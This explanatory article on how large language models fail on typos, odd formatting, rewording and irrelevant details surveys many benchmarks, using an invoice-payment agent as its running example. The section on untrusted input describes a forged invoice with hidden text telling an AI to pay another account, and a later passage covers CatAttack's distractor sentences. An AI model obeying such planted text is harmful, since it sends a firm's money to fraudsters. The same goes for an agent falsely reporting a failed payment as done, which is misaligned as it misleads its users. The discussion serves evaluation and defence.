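# Brittleness of large language models on messy inputs and real-world tasks, and its bearing on general intelligence

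## Clean tests, messy inputs and tasks that require action

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers train the models further to follow instructions, and people now use them to answer exam questions, fix software bugs and do office tasks. A model is brittle when it fails because of a change in the input or setting that would not make the task harder for a competent person. A typing error or a stray document in a folder can be enough. Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter and whether they count against the view that these models have general intelligence.

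Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The model then writes its reply one token at a time, each time calculating which tokens are likely to come next. The prompt is the text the model starts from, made up of the user's request and any standing instructions and documents that come with it. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

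An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. The harness is the software around the model that provides the tools, files and memory, and carries out the actions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, points out that an agent's score is therefore a score for the model and harness together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

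### How test questions get clean

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, is a good example of how test questions are tidied, because its organisers published their rules. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) required each question to be precise, unambiguous and solvable, in clear English, with a short answer that is easy to verify. They prohibited open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. About 13,000 questions that stumped the models went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who helped refine them in one round and chose among them in another. The resulting questions are far tidier than an ordinary email. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would not alone suggest "artificial general intelligence."

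Developers of benchmarks based on real work also filter out flawed tasks. SWE-bench is a collection of problem reports from open-source software projects, each with automatic tests that check whether a proposed fix works. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. They flagged 38.3% because the description left too much out, and 61.1% because the tests might reject a correct fix. OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all and kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, solved 33.2% of the cleaned set, compared with 16% of the original.

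The developers called vague descriptions "unfair", and some of the tasks were unfair. To pass one of them, a model had to reproduce a warning message word for word, although the problem report did not contain the message and the library's programmers had settled its wording in a discussion the model could not see. Failing a task like that is no evidence about the model. Anthropic advises test-writers that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt has passed, and that a task a leading model fails on every one of many attempts is most often broken. OpenAI has since stopped using the cleaned set too, as it announced in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

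But the screening removes vague requests as well as mistakes. Such requests are an ordinary part of office work, and whoever gets one asks a question or goes and looks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) came closer to office work, with 1,320 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations built from their own work and that take an expert seven hours on average. However, each task went through about five human reviews, and the prompt contained the full context. The OpenAI team listed the full context as a limitation, since finding out what the task is often takes effort at work, and they found that models did worse when the prompt supplied less.

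*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It found that 88% of the real requests stated little or nothing beyond the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. In tone, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark tasks were formal. The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests and gave both versions to seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The success rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with drops of 4.0 to 8.0 points for individual models. Casual wording by itself had only small effects. The drop came mainly from missing information, especially about what the program should do instead. Leaving that out lowered the success rate on bug fixes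 by about 8 points.

Some test-builders now leave some of the messiness of real questions in their prompts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) takes some of its prompts from places where people ask their own questions and barely edits them. It argues that a set of polished expert questions would miss important failures.

### One invoice, two versions

Suppose that a small publisher owes money to its printer, an invented firm by the name of Marlow Print. As a benchmark question, the matter might read like this:

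> Marlow Print's invoice no. 2047, dated 3 March, is for £1,840.00. The terms allow a 2% discount for payment within ten days. The customer pays on 11 March. How much should the customer pay? Give the amount in pounds, to two decimal places.

The answer is £1,803.20. The question gives exactly the facts required to work it out and specifies the format, and a program can mark the answer.

An agent might receive the same problem as a message from the office manager, who types on 11 March, "can you pay the marlow prnit invoice today thx". The agent has access to the publisher's payment system and a folder containing two invoices numbered 2047. One is for £1,840, and the other is a corrected invoice for £1,610, which Marlow Print issued after the publisher returned a damaged batch. With the discount, the correct payment is now £1,577.80. The publisher's supplier list gives an account that Marlow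 Print closed in January, and the corrected invoice gives a different one. The agent works all this out, fills in the payment form and submits it. Thirty seconds later, the system returns a timeout error.

The misspelling, both invoices and the old bank record belong to the input, because they would all appear in a complete written record of the case. The time-out belongs to the interaction, since it happens only when somebody tries to pay.

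| Difficulty | Where it lies | What a competent bookkeeper does |
|---|---|---|
| "marlow prnit" | Input | Reads past it |
| Two invoices with one number | Input | Compares them and pays the corrected one |
| Old account on the supplier list | Input, but settling it takes a further step | Rings Marlow Print on a number already on file |
| Time-out after pressing send | Interaction | Checks whether the money has left before trying again |

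The time-out is a harder problem than it looks, because an agent that gets no response from the payment system can't tell whether the printer has been paid. An agent that simply tries again may pay twice, while one that ends by reporting success may be wrong, and here that error costs real money.

Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most agent tests assume clean input and ready-made tools. Their benchmark, *AgentGym2*, has 437 tasks and includes both messy inputs and tasks that require action. In one task with messy input, a user looking for a Japanese animated series misremembers some of the details. In one that requires action, the agent must find an online source of World Bank figures to forecast China's national income. GPT-5, a model from 2025, averaged about 46% across all the tasks, but that average doesn't separate the two kinds of difficulty.

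### Uncleaned and untrusted

Engineers often call raw input "unsanitised", a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the input is uncleaned, with errors, clutter and gaps but no malicious intent, or that it is untrusted, because an outsider may have written part of it to steer the model.

The account number on the corrected invoice could be genuine or fraudulent. If Marlow Print really has changed banks, the only problem is that nobody has updated the supplier list. If a fraudster made the second invoice, an agent that sensibly relies on the newer document will send the fraudster the money. A cruder fraudster might write, in pale grey type at the foot of the page, that any AI system handling the document must pay a different account at once. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats such text as an instruction, even though it came from neither the model's user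 nor its operator.

Tidying the input does not prevent this kind of attack, because a forged invoice can be perfectly neat. Being good at handling mess may even make a model more vulnerable. The model copes with mess by guessing what people meant and acting on hints, and an attacker can exploit this when the model reads text from a stranger. Results on messy inputs therefore do not carry over to attacks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested agents with reworded instructions, altered date formats and failing tools but deliberately left out attacks, so an agent that did well in its tests might still pay a forged invoice.

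### Brittleness, difficulty and chance

An agent that pays Marlow Print the wrong sum may have failed because the task is too hard for it, rather than because it is brittle. If it also gets the clean question wrong, it has trouble with discounts even without the messy folder. And if the corrected invoice had never reached the folder, a bookkeeper would have paid the wrong sum too. Much of the drop that Kim and colleagues measured could be explained in a similar way. A human programmer who receives "this crashes, fix it" would also want to know what the program should do instead. The shorter request is therefore a harder task for anyone, and the 6.4-point drop is not a clean measure of brittleness.

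Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, deal with this by allowing only semantics-preserving perturbations, that is, changes to a prompt that leave the correct answer, and the information needed to find it, as they were. They then divide a model's uneven results into two parts. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $D$ stand for the question and $P$ for the version of its wording. Then

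$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The term with $\operatorname{Var}_D$ measures how much the average success rate differs from question to question, which is difficulty. The term with $\operatorname{Var}_P$ measures how often the result for a single question flips as the wording changes, which is brittleness. Suppose two models each answer the invoice question and a tax question, in ten wordings each. One model gets the invoice question right in all ten wordings and the tax question wrong in all ten. The other gets each question right in five wordings out of ten. Both score 50% with a total variance of 0.25, but all of the first model's variance is difficulty and all of the second's is brittleness. Among the models that Romanou and colleagues tested, brittleness made up at most about half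 of the variance. They call this figure an upper bound because they ran each version only once, and some answers would have flipped with no change of wording.

Some of the variation in scores is due to chance. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Output can vary even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most likely token, because small differences in rounding and in how the computer groups requests can change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs under the same conditions differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the gap. Runs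 often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and, because each step builds on the earlier ones, ended in quite different solutions. So if a score drops by two or three points in a single run after a change to the prompt, the drop may be due to chance.

The averages also don't show how reliably an agent completes the same task. An agent running DeepSWE-preview, an open model for programming, solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% figure matters if a programmer can run the agent again and keep the version that passes the tests, but a firm that uses an agent to pay its suppliers every week needs it to succeed every time, so the 15.5% figure is more relevant.

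A task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026) resembles the invoice example in that the agent has to process an expense claim. A Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, so it could nearly do the task, but not reliably. A Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three runs. Chance probably does not explain that result, but repeated runs alone cannot show whether the cause is difficulty or brittleness. That requires comparison with a clean version of the same task.

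Newer models can be much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the same score on all five runs for 48 of 50 tasks on a desktop computer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found less consistency in an agent running Claude Sonnet, which passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 every time. The difference may be partly because Astra had easier tasks, since about 87% of its attempts succeeded, compared with about 19% of the Sonnet agent's. But Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models released up to mid-2026 five times per task, found low consistency in all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

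A fair test of the invoice agent would therefore give it both versions many times, add the misspelling, the second invoice, the old bank record and the time-out one at a time, and have a bookkeeper do the same work. The agent would be brittle if it always answered the clean question correctly but, on the real request, regularly paid the old invoice or paid twice after the time-out when the bookkeeper did not. This could mean that the model lacks general intelligence, broadly the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. It could also have a narrower cause, such as too little practice with failing tools or a harness that doesn't let the model check the bank balance.

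## Typos, spacing, formatting and rewording

A bookkeeper who reads "can you pay the marlow prnit invoice today thx" barely notices the misspelling, but a language model receives different tokens when a word is misspelled. "Print" is probably a single token that appeared many times in the training data. "Prnit" is split into fragments, perhaps "pr" and "nit", and the model has to infer from the rest of the message that they stand for "print". A stray space has a similar effect, since "inv oice" also breaks into pieces that seldom occur together. Models often infer the right word, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure how often they don't.

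Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, damaged one word in ten in questions from four benchmarks. In one version they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "expkains", and in another they swapped two adjacent letters, as in "meltde". In a third, they added fillers such as "um" and "you know", which lengthen a prompt but leave its words intact. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5% of the clean problems, 70.6% of those with wrong keys and 56.9% of those with swapped letters. It solved 84.0% of those with fillers, so the extra length did almost no harm.

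Zhu and colleagues then examined the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. The damaged fragments attracted more attention than their number would suggest. Suppressing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points on GSM8K, so the model apparently needs the fragments to reconstruct the word. Restoring both the original words and the original pattern of attention recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of four models, while restoring the attention alone made all four worse.

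The size of the loss is less certain than its cause. In the main experiment, the GSM8K score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell 18 points when typos replaced letters with wrong keys and 28 points when they swapped letters. In a second experiment with the same model, benchmark and typo rate, the score fell only 5 points for wrong keys and 1 point for swapped letters. That gap is much too large to be chance. Zhu and colleagues also found that numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. If some of the typos fell on digits, they changed the correct answer, and a person would have got those problems wrong too.

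### Early tests and the way they marked answers

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues kept the questions the same and varied only the prompt's layout, such as its capitalization, spacing and separators. They used a method called FormatSpread to search for the best and worst of 320 layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between best and worst was 17.1 percentage points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, and the largest gaps were 87.6 and 56.2 points, respectively.

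PromptBench, a collection of tests from 2024, imitated users' mistakes by altering characters, words and sentences. As Sadrieh (2026) notes in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, these alterations were adversarial, meaning they were chosen to do damage. FormatSpread also searched for extremes. Both can show how badly a model may fail, but neither gives a good estimate of how often an ordinary typing error matters.

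Some of the early losses also came from how answers were scored. FormatSpread counted an answer from GPT-3.5 as correct only if the reply began with exactly the expected text. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with twelve prompt templates on six benchmarks. It found that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from such rigid matching, and from scoring methods that compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers instead of reading what it writes. Rigid matching may accept "B" and reject "the second option", although both mean the same thing.

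Typos can also cause this kind of false failure. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), the small model GPT-4.1 nano began several replies with "Likely a typo..." although the prompt had asked for only a multiple-choice answer. The model had detected the mistake and carried on, but a program that expected a bare letter might still have marked the reply wrong.

### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench is the broadest of these tests. Romanou and colleagues altered questions from eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU (school and university subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, require the model to write its answer. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, and six open models from the Llama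 and Qwen families.

They made four kinds of change:

- **Word-level changes** include typos, extra spaces, words split in two or run together, and the removal of short words such as "of".
- **Padding** puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement.
- **Paraphrasing** changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

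Three experts compared samples of original and altered questions to check that the answers were still the same. They focused on typos and on removed, split and merged words, since these were the most likely to damage the meaning. GPT-5 then classified 99.8% of 2,400 pairs as keeping all the crucial information. The five failures involved phrases such as "greater than", where a broken or missing word can change the logic of a question.

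This table gives the points that five of the models lost, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Clean score (%) | Typos | Extra spaces | Quotation marks at each end | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
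| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | None (scores rose) |

The worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.49 points and GPT-5's by 9.32. Much smaller open models lost about as much, so greater size and better training had not removed the problem by 2025. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues mention that the harm may be small because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its more standard phrasing may be easier for another language model to process than odd human phrasing.

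The headline result, that performance can fall by about 21%, comes from the weakest model in the main test, Llama 3.1 8B, which dropped from 43.5% to 21.9% when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end. This drop may overstate how much the quotation marks confused the model, because many of the replies probably contained no answer that the marking program could find. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the score with the quotation marks was only 10.7%, lower than random guessing among four options would give.

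On the programming test, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because the model copied the errors into its own code. It wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which have the right logic but can't run because of errors a programmer would have fixed without thinking.

A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Adding extra quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking most. Several of the models were only two or three points apart to begin with, so small differences in how much their scores fell were enough to swap them, which makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. Still, a buyer shouldn't choose between two models because of a two-point lead on clean questions.

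### The brittleness score

The variance formula that separates difficulty from brittleness can be written more briefly as

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}},$$

where $V_{\text{item}}$ is the part due to difficulty and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ the part due to wording. The brittleness score of a model is the share that comes from wording. Romanou and colleagues add up the variances over all benchmarks $b$ before dividing:

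$$\Pi=\frac{\sum_b V_{\text{prompt},b}}{\sum_b\left(V_{\text{item},b}+V_{\text{prompt},b}\right)}.$$

Suppose a model is asked four questions, each in four wordings. It gets two questions right in every wording, the third right in two wordings and the fourth wrong in every wording, so its success rates are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. For a question with success rate $p$, the variance between wordings is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for the third question and zero for the rest, so the average, $V_{\text{prompt}}$, is 0.25/4, or 0.0625. The variance between the four success rates, $V_{\text{item}}$, is about 0.172. The brittleness score is $V_{\text{prompt}}$ divided by the sum of the two variances, which is 0.0625/0.234, or about 27%.

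Now suppose a better model has success rates of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. One question still flips, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is again 0.0625. But the model no longer has a question it always fails, so $V_{\text{item}}$ drops to about 0.047. Its brittleness score is about 57%, more than twice the first model's, although its accuracy is 87.5% rather than 62.5% and it is no more sensitive to wording.

A large share of variance from wording can therefore mean that a model has few other weaknesses left. A benchmark can look brittle for the same reason. More than half of the variance on MMLU came from wording, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to models having largely mastered the content. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones, but the number of points lost is a better guide to which model is safer to use.

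### What the Brittlebench losses include

By default, Brittlebench gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, a much higher rate than in an ordinary email. The office manager made one typo in nine words. The extra-space setting was also severe, with a 10% chance of a gap after every character. On average, it would have added four or five gaps to the office manager's nine-word message, most of them in the middle of words. The reported losses are therefore for badly damaged text, and lighter damage should usually cause smaller ones. When the researchers varied the number of typos for two of the larger open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased.

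The worst-case figures are also for the most harmful change in each group. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the differences are probably due to chance, and picking the worst tends to exaggerate the loss. The averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks too. The 95% confidence interval is 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's loss of 9.32, and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude's loss of 6.49.

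GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Recent models can write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and users can choose how much reasoning the model does. Near the lowest setting, GPT-5 had little opportunity to notice a damaged word and work out what it should have been.

Romanou and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning in Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, missing words or extra spaces. Without written reasoning, the model's accuracy fell from 92.00% on clean questions to 89.21% on damaged ones, a loss of 2.79 points. With it, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%, a loss of 2.38 points. Reasoning therefore improved accuracy on both kinds of question but did little to narrow the gap between them. These losses are not comparable with the 6.49-point loss in the main results, because they are averages over three kinds of damage and exclude every question where the program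 failed to extract an answer. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the written reasoning as slightly worse on damaged questions, which may be why reasoning did not narrow the gap further.

### Lighter errors

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, used errors closer to those in ordinary messages. They took French questions from seven kinds of task and removed apostrophes or accents or added keyboard typos, changing at most about one word in ten. They did not alter numbers or other words that the answer depended on. Across six open models, the heavier level of errors lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points overall. Keyboard typos lowered it most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. In both model families, the larger models lost less accuracy.

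The errors mostly changed answers that the model had nearly got wrong without them. Yu and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap in probability between a model's top two options, and found that the flips from right to wrong clustered in the quarter with the narrowest gaps. In one close case, the question asked for 30,000 divided by 10 and then by 10 again. Qwen3 14B chose the right answer, 300, after the researchers had removed some of the accents, but switched to a wrong one after they removed another, even though the accent had no bearing on the sum.

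The harm from small errors also varies widely between models. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models on matching requests to a voice assistant with one of 60 labels, such as one for setting an alarm. Among the 28 models that could do the task reasonably well, removing punctuation made almost no difference, and swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Typos lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 points and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 25.9. The model that scored highest on the unaltered requests lost 11.7 points. These typo results come from a single random set of typos, but they vary so much between models that an average would be misleading.

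Putting everything in lower case caused no drop at all in the performance of any of the 28 models. The requests came from *MASSIVE* (2022), whose sample English request, "i would like to listen to pop music please", is already in lower case. If the other requests are too, the test changed nothing, so the result is not evidence of robustness.

A difficult benchmark can also hide the effect of typos, because a model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose. *LANTERN* (2026) found that more typos steadily lowered the scores of small open models on MMLU but had no clear effect on the much harder GPQA.

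### Rewording

Studies of paraphrase disagree more sharply than studies of typos. In Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.38 points from any kind of paraphrase. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found losses of 6 to 10 points in two small models on school science questions. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models and found that synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by only 1.64. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points from the synonyms.

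The synonyms sometimes damaged the questions. One MMLU item concerns Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". In the altered version, this became "Ladder of necessities", and one of the wrong options changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student who had learned the usual terms would also find this harder. The program that chose the synonyms had instructions to preserve technical vocabulary but failed to do so here. The 7.72-point figure therefore includes some questions that the rewording made harder for anyone.

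Results on another test fit this explanation. Kostić and colleagues also reworded open-ended clinical questions, where the model writes an answer instead of choosing between short technical phrases. For 14 of the 23 models, the loss from synonyms was too small to distinguish from chance.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that models' choices can remain stable when questions are carefully reworded. The researchers asked models to set priorities, for example between an unframed watercolour and a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain. They discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges faulted. Four models answered 262 reworded questions four times each, and none showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices, even at the lowest reasoning setting. The questions have no correct answers, so the results can't show whether rewording affects accuracy.

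### Newer models and more reasoning

The best available test suggests that reasoning at length makes a model more vulnerable to typos, though one might expect it to correct them before starting on the problem. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, released in 2026, with reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high. On clean questions the two versions scored almost the same, at 90.8% and 90.5%, respectively. When one word in ten contained a mistyped letter, the score fell by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 points with high reasoning. Swapped letters lowered the scores by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively.

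These results come from 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two versions may be partly chance. Even so, they make it unlikely that long reasoning solves the problem by itself. A model that misreads a number at the start can reason flawlessly to the wrong answer. But the size of the losses varied widely between this study's experiments, and damaged numbers may have made some problems impossible to solve. The study would be worth repeating with the numbers left intact.

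The strongest evidence on newer models comes from scientific perturbations, not simply spelling mistakes. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multi-turn scientific tasks. Thirteen types of perturbation reduced average accuracy from 88.67% to 83.18%. The models of mid-2026 were therefore still sensitive to altered inputs, although some of the perturbations may have made the tasks harder. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on ordinary typing errors with full reasoning and repeated runs.

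### Why the same meaning can give different answers

Broken tokens can't explain sensitivity to a correctly spelled paraphrase. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a more general account. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, or vector. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token $y$. If the vectors are close together, then approximately

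$$\left|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right|\le\left\lVert\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\right\rVert\cdot\left\lVert h_1-h_0\right\rVert.$$

The left side is how much the answer changes with the wording. On the right, the first factor is how steeply the answer changes with the vector, and the second is the distance between the two prompts. If either factor were close to zero, the model would have to answer both prompts in almost the same way.

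An image classifier gives different photographs of a cat increasingly similar vectors over many of its layers. Liu and Chu found that language models instead move prompts with the same meaning further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the prompts' vectors grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The first factor shrank, but not by enough to keep the product small. Nothing in the model therefore guarantees that two equivalent prompts will get the same answer.

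The argument shows that large differences are possible, not that they will occur, because the upper limit can be high even when the actual difference is zero. The formula is also an approximation for vectors that are close together, but the main finding is that they move apart. Liu and Chu partly answer this with an experiment. When they forced the two vectors to be equal at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell. All of their models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the account has not been tested on models like GPT-5.

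### Training models to ignore wording

Training a model on many phrasings of each task helps less than one might hope, partly because different phrasings can produce conflicting updates. Each training example produces a gradient, which indicates whether to raise or lower each parameter and by how much. In a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh found that for 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two phrasings of the same task had opposite signs. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and the conflicts cancelled out about a fifth of their total size.

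Sadrieh's two methods resolve conflicts between phrasings before updating the model. For each parameter, they find the direction in which most of the phrasings would move it and average only the changes in that direction. One method first discards the smallest changes, while the other discards some at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. In tests on four models, these methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same example with little loss of accuracy, provided that training updated all of a model's parameters. Adding more phrasings without these methods raised accuracy but did not reliably make the answers more consistent.

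The thesis also helps explain why users can't avoid the problem by finding one good phrasing for their requests. On average, 54% of the variability came from the combination of phrasing and example. A phrasing that helped with one example often hurt with another, and few phrasings were best or worst throughout.

The methods deal with different instructions for the same task, so they may not help with misspelled words. Correcting the text first is a simpler option, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the French study, an ordinary grammar checker recovered between 0.21 and 0.92 points for the six models at the heavier setting. Zhu and colleagues found that neither spell-checking nor asking a model to repair the text consistently restored accuracy. A checker can also introduce errors by "correcting" a product code or a surname, which is a risk for a firm named Marlow Print.

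### People and the same altered questions

These losses count as brittleness only if the change would not have troubled a competent person. Most of the researchers either assume this or ask people to check the questions. The experts who checked Brittlebench saw each altered question beside the original, so they could confirm that the necessary information was still there, but they did not have to answer from the damaged version alone. Even a careful reader might make a few more mistakes with half the words misspelled.

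Two studies gave people and models the same altered items. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020) used sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Small changes to the sentences lowered average accuracy by similar amounts in people and in the models of the time. But people remained far more accurate, and the models that had no special training for the task changed their answers much more often than people did. Average accuracy doesn't show these changed answers, because a switch from wrong to right cancels out a switch from right to wrong.

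*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with newer models on everyday reasoning problems. Changing a single word sometimes raised or lowered accuracy in both groups, and their errors were often alike. A drop in accuracy after a small rewording therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks something people have. Neither study tested typing errors, so it remains unclear how much of GPT-5's 9.32-point drop a careful human reader would also have shown.

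## Irrelevant details and altered versions of familiar problems

A good paraphrase preserves a question's content, but other tests change it slightly. Some add a distractor, which is material irrelevant to the answer. Others pose a problem that looks familiar but has an unfamiliar answer. Distractors are common in office work. If Marlow Print's invoice mentioned that two of the boxes had blue lids, a bookkeeper would not adjust the payment.

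### Small kiwis and sleeping cats

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways. The reasoning needed stayed the same, but the 25 models tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Some of the original questions may have leaked into the training data, which would have inflated the original scores.

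A variant called GSM-NoOp adds a clause to each problem that seems to matter but doesn't. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell in every model tested. It fell by more than 65% for the small model Phi-3-mini, and significantly even for o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question, without the extra clause, did little to help most of them.

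Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally, but the kiwi problem doesn't establish this. School word problems seldom contain a number that the pupil doesn't need, so a child who has learned to use every number might subtract the small kiwis too. The researchers did not test any children.

Later work suggests that the distractor disrupts the choice of what to add or subtract, which is one step of a fairly orderly process. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, using their own NoOp questions because the originals are not public. They paired each distracting clause with a neutral one of the same length with the same numbers. Where the model solved the neutral version and failed the distracting one, they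 copied its internal state from the first run into the second. Up to layer 22 of the model's 80 layers, the swap made the right answer as likely as on the neutral question. By layer 36 it had almost no effect. Other experiments indicated that the model chooses its operations between those layers, so the clause apparently disrupts that choice and not the reading of the story or the arithmetic.

Qu and Gomes also doubled the output of 134 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, whose output had been counteracting the wrong plan. This corrected 51% of the failures. But doubling the output of a similar number of random heads elsewhere corrected 19%, so almost any disturbance could reverse some of the wrong answers.

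A distractor can be completely unrelated to the problem. CatAttack, which Rajeev and colleagues published in 2025, appends sentences such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to maths problems. The researchers used an automatic search to find sentences that caused errors in DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, then tried them on reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1. The sentence about cats more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. According to *ExtendAttack* (2025), such facts sometimes lead a model into longer, incorrect derivations, but *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that CatAttack did not reliably produce long reasoning.

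Even a doubled error rate may be a small increase in absolute terms. If a model gets 2% of problems wrong, doubling that rate means two more errors per hundred problems. The search also selected sentences because they caused errors, so the result can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary irrelevant remark would cause one.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

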